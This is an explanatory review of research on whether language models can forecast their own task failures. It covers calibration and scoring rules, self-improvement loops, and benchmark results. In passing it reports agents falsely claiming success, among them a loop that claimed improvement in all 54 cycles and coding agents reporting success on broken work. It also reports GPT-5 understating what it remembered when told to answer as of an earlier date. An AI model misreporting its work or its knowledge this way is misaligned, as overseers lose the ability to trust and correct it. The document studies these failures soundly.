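# Can language models predict which tasks they will fail at?

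## What it means for a model to predict its own failures

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Agents fail often enough that anyone giving one a task would want to know how likely it is to succeed, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the model. A self-assessment is a model's estimate of whether it will succeed at a task, is succeeding, or has succeeded.

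*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of an engineer who needs to repair an error in a login service. Before she hands the job to a coding agent, she asks for its chance of success and gets an estimate of 72%, on the grounds that the error message points straight at the problem. The estimate rises to 78% during the work and 92% once the patch is finished. When she asks again and tells the reviewing agent to look for faults, the estimate is 85%. The patch fails. In the paper's experiments, the estimating agents run on the same underlying model as the agent that writes the patch, so their estimates differ because of what each estimator can see and how the question is worded, not because of ability.

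A single failed patch is weak evidence against a model's 92% forecast of success, since a forecaster who says 92% should be wrong eight times in a hundred. Judging the estimates requires a record over many tasks. Their accuracy matters most for AI systems that improve themselves with little human help, because such a system must keep deciding what to try next and whether the last change worked. If its self-assessments are not accurate enough to guide those decisions, they could misdirect its effort and hide weaknesses from the people in charge.

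### When to ask, and how

Kaddour and colleagues define P(IS), short for "probability that I succeed", as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a given task, conditional on the information available when the question is asked. Only this information changes as the agent works.

A model's estimate of whether it will succeed is a forecast if it is made before the attempt, when the model has only the task description and, for a coding task, perhaps a view of the files without permission to run or change them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) call this in-advance confidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They point out that a model that reasons at length before it answers can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning, so its estimate is no longer a forecast. They therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step tasks.

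An estimate made during the attempt can also use the steps taken so far. If estimates fell reliably as a run went wrong, someone could stop the run early or call in a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with such estimates. First, only the longer runs reach the later checkpoints, so an estimate at step 40 covers a different set of runs from an estimate at step 5. Second, the estimates for each step are not enough to work out the chance of completing the task. Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time, so that 0.5 is the right estimate for either. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.25, but the agent finishes half its tasks if the steps always succeed or fail together, and none if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

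After an attempt, a model can inspect its finished work. If no independent test of the result exists, people usually ask the model at this point whether it succeeded. The question should also be easiest to answer then, but Kaddour and colleagues found that seeing the finished code patch tended not to help.

One way to get the number is stated confidence, a probability the model writes out in words or figures. This requires only the model's text output and little compute, but Lin and colleagues note that the stated value shifts with the wording of the question and tends to be a high, round number. It is also generated text, so it can be right on average over thousands of tasks without reflecting anything inside the model that bears on the task at hand.

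Answer consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If eight out of ten attempts at a sum give 42, the score is 0.8. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Consistency is harder to measure for an agent because every attempt is a full run, which may be slow and expensive, and because it is hard to define when two attempts are the same. Two different database queries can return the same result, while identical requests to a web service can return different results an hour apart. Strictly speaking, consistency isn't a forecast, because it can only be measured after the model has made the attempts.

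A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, rather than on its answers. Here, the probe predicts whether the model will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a typical method for coding agents. It averages the final-layer activations over the agent's actions, excluding the act of submitting, and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It then fits a logistic regression (a standard formula that turns numbers into a probability) to past successes and failures, and tests it on runs kept out of the fitting. Once trained, a probe takes little compute to run, but it requires past runs with known outcomes and access to the model's internals, which many companies do not expose.

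*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployed systems often have no access to the model's internals, repeated runs or labelled past runs, which leaves stated confidence. Its method builds on stated confidence by splitting the claim "the task is done" into smaller claims. For an agent that has repaired a function for computing averages, these might include that the reported bug is gone and that no new defect has appeared. A model looks at the relevant steps of the run and states its confidence in each claim, and these confidences are multiplied to give the estimate for the whole task.

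### Ten tasks and two forecasters

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves three. Its base rate, the share of tasks it solves, is 0.3. Forecaster A gives every task a 0.3 chance of success. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to the three tasks the model goes on to solve and 0.7 to the seven it fails.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the model should solve 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success. A is perfectly calibrated, but B is not, because the model solved none of the tasks to which B gave a 70% chance.

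Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the base rate. B's average is 0.76, so B is overconfident by 0.46. A negative figure would mean underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gaps more finely. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups of similar value, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52 for B and 0 for A. The result depends on the grouping. Putting every forecast above 0.5 into a single group would lower B's ECE to 0.46, and Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best.

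Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the model will solve than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success was given a higher probability than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting half. B gave the success a higher probability in all 21 possible pairs, so its AUROC is 1. A's forecasts tie in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

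The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21 for A and (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.346 for B.

A scores better than B on every measure except AUROC, but B is more useful. Someone with time for only three of the ten tasks could choose the three B rates highest, which are exactly the ones the model can do. A gives no reason to prefer any task over another, and three picked at random would yield 0.9 successes on average. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate, which is all A provides, from knowing which particular answers are errors.

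B's predictions can also be corrected. Someone who has seen the outcomes can replace B's 0.9 with 1 and its 0.7 with 0, which removes every error. Even a crude correction, subtracting 0.46 from each prediction, gives B a better Brier score than A, and it requires only the base rate and B's average prediction. A can't be improved this way because it always predicts 0.3, so any rule applied to its predictions would give the same number every time.

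| Forecaster | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B: 0.9 on successes, 0.7 on failures | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.346 |
| B minus 0.46: 0.44 and 0.24 | 0 | 0.336 | 1 | 0.134 |
| B fully rescaled: 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC stays the same when B's forecasts shift because it depends only on their order, which does not change. Zero overconfidence is also weak evidence of good forecasts. In the third line, the shifted forecasts are too low for the successes and too high for the failures, but the two errors cancel in the average.

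The Brier score combines both qualities, and a standard decomposition that Lin and colleagues set out separates them. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the predictions tell tasks apart, plus a term fixed by the base rate (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). A scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and B scores 0.346 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.346. B tells tasks apart as well as possible, but its miscalibration penalty is larger than the 0.21 subtracted for this. Rescaling B's predictions removes the penalty without changing how well they tell tasks apart.

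*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of ECE, using the example of a model that is right half the time. An estimator that always says 0.5 gets a perfect ECE of 0, while one that says 0.75 for every correct answer and 0.25 for every wrong one gets 0.25, even though it separates them perfectly. Both types occur in practice. King and colleagues tested one estimator that looked well calibrated but ranked runs barely better than chance. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the second type when leading models judged biological hypotheses rather than their own chances of success. The models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities tended to be too low and scored no better than always guessing the base rate.

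B's advantage depends on rescaling its figures, which requires known outcomes from tasks similar to the ones to come. Without any known outcomes, A would be safer to rely on, because anyone who took B's raw figures at face value would expect seven or eight successes and get three.

### Where the estimates enter an improvement loop

In an improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly picks tasks or changes, tries them, judges the result, and updates itself or its tools. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, divide the work into proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying modifications. These modifications can change the model's parameters or the prompts, memory and tools around it. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, study a simple loop that improves machine-learning code. An agent proposes an edit, runs a full training job, and keeps the edit if the measured result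 improves.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a more guarded version, in which a research agent improves the files that define it:

1. A selection rule picks an earlier version of the agent as the starting point.
2. A supervising model reads the records of recent runs and looks for weaknesses.
3. It proposes one limited edit and writes down the evidence, the suspected cause and the failures it expects the edit to fix.
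4. A fixed program that the agent cannot alter checks that the edit touches only permitted files, twelve at most.
5. The same program grades the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. It accepts the edit only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost stays within one and a half times the old one. It sets aside any gain above 0.3 for a person to examine, presumably because a jump that large is more likely a fault in the test than a triumph.
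6. It compares the predicted fixes with the measured ones, and a supervising model whose predictions keep failing gets fewer turns.

Self-assessment enters such a loop when the system chooses what to work on. In Ji and Ding's setting, every bad choice wastes a training run. If the system just runs the candidate it rates most promising, only the ranking matters, and a forecaster like B would work without correction. The probabilities themselves matter when a model selects practice tasks at the edge of its ability. A model that rates its chances at 50% when they are 10% will fill its practice with tasks it cannot yet learn from. Underestimates are harder to notice, because the system never runs the ideas it wrongly rejects and so gets no results that would reveal the mistake.

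The next place an error can enter is the decision whether a change helped. *Infinity Machine* uses an external check, which tests the outcome without relying on the model's own account. Without such a check, the loop depends on the model's judgment, and a model that approves every change filters out nothing. That is roughly what happened in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), where an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. Wrongly accepting a bad change does more damage than wasting a run, because the next round starts from that change. *CARE* (2026), on a self-improving customer-service system, gives this as the reason for using a separate model to diagnose failures, since a model that diagnosed its own "would reinforce its own errors". The correction for Forecaster B also becomes less accurate unless someone keeps measuring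 outcomes, because each accepted change makes the system slightly different from the one whose outcomes set the correction.

Finally, a model reports to its overseers, the people (or the monitoring systems they run) who decide what an AI system may do. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it a false success when an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system it was working on shows otherwise. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests one way this happens. A coding agent working in business software got an error message whenever its code was malformed, but usually got none when its code ran properly and did the wrong thing for the business. The agent almost always reported success.

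Overseers might accept any work rated above 0.5 and review the rest. With A's ratings, they would review all ten results, which is safe but saves no time. With B's rescaled ratings, they would accept the three good results and review the seven failures. With B's original ratings, they would accept all ten. They would then be using seven failed results and, having reviewed nothing, would have no recorded outcomes to show that B's ratings needed rescaling.

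## What theory says about useful forecasts and the causes of overconfidence

An overseer who accepts any work rated above 0.5 is treating a bad result as exactly as costly as a good one is valuable. Other stakes need other cut-offs. Suppose success brings a gain b, failure costs c, and leaving the task alone costs nothing. Attempting a task with probability p of success is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if

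p > c / (b + c).

If a working patch saves an engineer one hour and a broken one wastes three, a coding agent should attempt only repairs with more than a 75% chance of success. If a broken patch wastes only six minutes, the threshold falls to about 9%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970.

A wrong forecast does harm only when it falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. In the ten-task example, forecaster B gave 0.9 to the three tasks the model could do and 0.7 to the seven it could not. At a cut-off of 0.75, B's uncorrected forecasts lead to the right decision on all ten. At a cut-off of 0.5, the agent attempts all ten, and if each success gains one unit and each failure loses one, it ends up four units worse off than if it had attempted none.

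### Scoring rules that reward honesty

To get honest probabilities from a forecaster, one can pay it 1 − (q − Y)², where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this rule to train agents.

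Scoring rules that look similar to the squared rule can still reward exaggeration. Let q be the forecast probability of success, and let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 60%, the rule 1 − |q − Y| gives an expected score of 0.52 for forecasting 0.6 and 0.6 for forecasting 1, so a forecaster does better by claiming certainty. The squared rule, 1 − (q − Y)², gives an expected score of 0.76 for the honest forecast and 0.6 for the exaggerated one.

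Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores for single thresholds, which links them directly to the decision threshold. For the Brier score, the user's threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user acts whenever the forecast q exceeds t, gaining 1 − t on success and losing t on failure. Averaged over all values of t, the payoff is qY − q²/2, where Y is 1 on success and 0 on failure. This is half the Brier reward plus a term that depends only on the outcome, so the Brier score measures how useful a forecast would be to someone whose stakes are unknown.

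### The limit set by chance

Even a forecaster that reports the true probability of success, p, has an expected loss of p(1 − p), the last term in the formula. For a task the model solves on 60% of tries, this term is 0.24, and no forecast made before the attempt can score better on average than a forecast of 0.6. Forecasting 1 before each success and 0 before each failure would require information that does not exist yet. More information may exist once the agent has started, because a wrong turn lowers the chance of success and a good forecaster could notice it. Hathidara found that a trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

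Chance limits AUROC as well. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A forecaster who knows these odds exactly has an AUROC of 0.81. If the model instead has a 60% chance of solving every task, the best possible AUROC is 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean that a model knows little about its abilities or that its failures are mostly random. Distinguishing the two requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

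*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports such repeated runs. Its test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers, averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on this stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. A perfect forecaster could predict those failures. The other half came from questions the model sometimes got right, where the best forecast is the probability of a correct answer.

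Luck has less effect on whether the strongest models solve a question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of solving a question at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times, so if it fails a question once, it will probably fail it again. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chances of 83.6% and 52.6%. On short questions, then, luck does little to explain why a leading model fails to predict its mistakes. Long agent tasks may differ, because they have many more steps where a model can go wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so their failure rates do not apply to everyday use.

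Repeatable failures can still be hard to predict. Among the top 12 models, failing one question was only a weak sign that the model would fail its close variants (the correlation within groups was 0.09 to 0.20). A model's general weakness at counting objects, for example, would not predict which pictures it will miscount. Human intuition about difficulty is also a poor guide. Across 19 categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. A model that learned from human writing what counts as hard might therefore be confident on tasks it will fail, though the experiment did not test this. Different models tended to fail the same questions, and in one group 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Other models' results may therefore predict a model's failures better than its own estimates of difficulty.

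### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration is the general name for rescaling forecasts to fit past outcomes, as with Forecaster B. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, α and β, in the formula

log-odds of corrected forecast = α × log-odds of stated forecast + β.

The log-odds of a probability q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). Changing β moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing α spreads them out or pulls them together. With α = 1 and β = −1.5, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.67 and a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.25.

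This correction can remove overconfidence but cannot improve discrimination. It keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as α is positive, and tasks with equal forecasts still have equal forecasts afterward. Telling those tasks apart requires new information about them.

A correction can become outdated when the tasks change, as well as when the model does. Moon recalibrated small open models' estimates of whether their answers were correct, then used a cut-off outside the model to decide which answers to keep. Moon compared this with letting the models decide for themselves, under an instruction to give only an answer or "I abstain". The outside cut-off did better at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon fitted the correction to the test questions. It did worse at a threshold of 0.75 when Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another.

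### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to how developers train and test models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. This tends to produce good calibration, because a model that gives too much probability to some class of statements can improve its predictions by giving it less. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but not after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

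A calibrated model still makes false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the data allows it to work them out. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" then, but Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One was SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it cannot fix a bug in real software gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

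Their remedy is to take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to state this in the question. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is the rule for attempting a task again, with b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% case, apparently a slip.)

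In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The instructions had removed the reward for guessing, so the models either overestimated their chances of being correct or did not use accurate estimates when deciding whether to answer.

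The experiment also showed how accuracy scores can lead developers to reject a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. On ordinary questions that mentioned no penalty, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61. But when the researchers rescored the same answers and subtracted a point for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

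The incentive argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't fully explain why a model states too high a probability. A model could guess an answer that it thinks has a 10% chance of being right, and still say "10%" when asked. Right-or-wrong grading ignores the stated probability, so it gives the model no reason to inflate that number or to make it accurate. However, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on such grades often makes calibration worse, and counters this by adding a Brier term to the reward.

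Models can also give wrong answers without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can repeat common human misconceptions, and a penalty for errors will not stop a model from repeating one that it gives a 95% chance of being true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human preferences also causes overconfidence, because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Changing the tests would not remove this cause.

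Moon raises a more practical difficulty, which is that a model that often declines to answer may just be reacting to the wording of the prompt. Among 12 versions of small open models, adding the instruction to give only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger models in the 2026 experiment did respond to the stakes, though not enough.

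Two training studies give the incentive argument some support. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that rarely declined to answer, even on questions it would get wrong. After training that gave full reward for admitting uncertainty, it declined 55.2% of the questions in one trivia set, mostly those it would otherwise have answered incorrectly. The model may already have been able to predict which questions it would get wrong but lacked an incentive to decline them, although the training could also have created that ability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

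Popular tests have changed little since the 2025 paper. The 2026 version still found that most of them reward guessing, and *Humanity's First Exam*, published that November, marks every answer right or wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, but earned no credit for doing so. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models hedged more often when they were wrong.

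### How a judge's errors add up in a loop

Suppose an improvement loop proposes 100 changes, of which 30 are real improvements. A judge that approves 90% of the good changes and 60% of the bad ones accepts 27 good and 42 bad, so 61% of the accepted changes are bad. If the judge instead approves only 10% of the bad changes, it accepts 7 of them, and the bad share falls to 21%.

If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the loop should accept a change only when it is more likely good than bad. A change that the lenient judge approves has only a 39% chance of being good, so the loop should reject it. If the loop accepts such changes, it gets steadily worse, even though the judge approves nine out of ten good changes. Approving all the good changes would barely help, since 58% of the accepted changes would still be bad. For the loop to improve, the judge must approve fewer than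 39% of the bad changes while still approving nine out of ten good ones.

Approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by the ratio of the judge's approval rate for good changes to its rate for bad ones. This ratio is 1.5 for the lenient judge and 9 for the strict one. The agent that claimed an improvement in all 54 of its cycles had a ratio of 1, so its approval carried no information. As good changes become rarer, the ratio has to rise to keep approvals equally reliable. If only 10 of the 100 changes are good, even the strict judge approves 9 good changes and 9 bad ones.

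Requiring the lenient judge to approve each change twice would lower the share of approved changes that are bad from 61% to 51% only if its two verdicts were independent. A model that reviews the same change again may well repeat its mistake, in which case the second approval adds little.

Always choosing the option with the highest forecast creates a further bias. Suppose ten ideas each have a 30% chance of working, and a forecaster gives each one 0.1 or 0.5 at random. Its forecasts average 0.3, so overall it is not overconfident. But at least one idea will almost certainly get 0.5. If a loop always runs the top-rated idea, the forecaster will be overconfident by 0.2 on the ideas the loop runs, because they still work only 30% of the time. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

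Strict calibration would prevent this. If half the ideas rated 0.5 succeeded, picking them for their rating would not change that. Calibration is hard to check for very high forecasts because they are rare. A loop that searches for ideas with high forecasts will also tend to find the kinds of idea that its forecaster overrates, and past results may include few of those. Measured scores have the same problem, since the best of many noisy test results is probably partly due to luck. A fresh test of the winner would give a fairer estimate.

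Researchers cannot derive from theory the approval rates that determine whether a loop improves or declines. They also cannot use theory to determine whether an overconfident model has a better estimate that it fails to report, which different training might bring out, or has no better estimate. Answering either question requires experiments that compare a model's self-assessments with known outcomes.

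## Experiments that ask models what they know

The simplest of these experiments use short questions with known answers. A researcher can ask a model thousands of these questions, grade the replies automatically, and compare the grades with the model's estimates of its own success.

### Two measurements from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic that asked models what they know. Most of the tests used models trained only to predict text, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

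P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being right. The model first answers a question. The researchers show it the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it gives to "(A)" as its next word. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples they were fairly well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

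P(IK), short for "I know", is a forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. They then added a small extra output and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, the share of its answers that were correct. On new trivia questions, the forecasts were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

The forecasts were less reliable on other kinds of task:

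| Task | AUROC / Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On new tasks, the trivia-trained forecaster erred mostly toward underconfidence. In arithmetic, it ranked questions very well but gave poor probabilities, and in story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything. Training on four kinds of task improved its ranking of the word problems, which it had still never seen, but made it overconfident about them. It would therefore be hard to tell which way to correct such forecasts in an improvement loop that keeps moving on to new kinds of task.

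### Asking for a number

Since then, developers have added more reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage, and many no longer let users see next-word probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that training on human feedback made a model look badly miscalibrated, but that flattening its probabilities by one fixed factor mostly corrected this on three tests.

Most researchers now ask the model to state its confidence, which can lose information contained in its next-word probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two measures on 2,487 medical exam questions, using models that are now old. The models typically stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their next-word probabilities were also high, but more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

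More recent models still tend to be overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people. The pattern can arise without a motive such as vanity, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier.

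Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, which let them vary difficulty without changing the subject. The models predicted the person's age at death and stated the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true figure was 9.6%. Over all the ranges, five models that reason at length did much better than six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence against a true 54.2%, and the chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. However, a model can work out these probabilities from facts about human lifespans, so it can do well here without knowing anything about its own abilities.

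The wording of the question also affects how accurately models predict their success. *Beyond Confidence (2026)* found that all 12 models it tested were overconfident on hard tasks, by 0.20 to 0.63. On standard tasks, estimates based on how much effort a task would take were closer than stated confidence to the real success rate for ten of the 12 models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts the model had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at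 0.103, almost level with a human volunteer at 0.105.

That tie overstates the models' ability to tell which of their answers were right. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every question. The volunteer's question-by-question estimates therefore improved on a constant estimate by much more than Gemini's did. But this was one person, who had internet access and may have known which answers a search had confirmed.

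On some questions, a model's stated confidence doesn't help predict whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score was mostly useful for identifying which model had produced it.

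### Claiming to know too little

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model made the opposite mistake. The paper's benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. It is meant for people who test forecasting on past events, where a model that remembers the outcome has an unfair advantage. In one prompt, the model has to pick the correct value from three or four options. In another, each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

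The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 scored 76% but claimed to know only 38% of the facts.

The real gap is smaller than the difference between those two numbers. The 38% covers all 2,226 facts, but other figures in the paper imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340. Some of its correct answers were probably also lucky guesses. If it guessed blindly at every value it didn't know, it would need to know about 67% of them to score 76%. By that estimate, it underclaimed by about 20 percentage points, not 38.

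GPT-5 chose the right share price from four options 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of share prices. This gap may partly reflect a strict reading of "know", since a vague memory can be enough to choose among four prices but not to state one to the cent.

GPT-5's claims about what it knew helped predict its accuracy. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not know. Part of this difference came from recognising which facts were too recent for it to know, and among facts from the same period the gap was 18 points. Smaller models overestimated what they knew, whereas GPT-5 underestimated it. Qwen3-8B, for example, claimed to know 71% of the facts but answered 36% correctly.

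An instruction could also change how often a model claimed to know an outcome, with little effect on its accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before the event, the rate at which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Someone who believed its denials would have mistaken memory for forecasting skill.

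### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its self-assessment by declining a question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent benchmarking firm, uses difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Wrong answers lose points and refusals do not, which removes the usual reward for guessing. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

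wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly. On the rest, it usually admits that it doesn't know. In November 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that month and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at maximum effort.

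The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Claude answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Gemini answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

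A low rate also doesn't prove self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Measuring discrimination would also require knowing how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly. Gemini's lower accuracy could come from knowing less or from declining too often.

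The best net score has risen from slightly above zero, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, to 54 on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, though greater knowledge raises this score as well as greater restraint. Companies also use the name "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% within hours, far below any rate Artificial Analysis has found for the company's recent models.

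### Games that avoid self-description

A model's stated confidence can change while its ability stays the same. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that when three models answered in the role of an expert or a layperson, their stated confidence followed the stereotype of that role, but their accuracy did not change. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed an approach from animal research, where subjects show their confidence through their choices.

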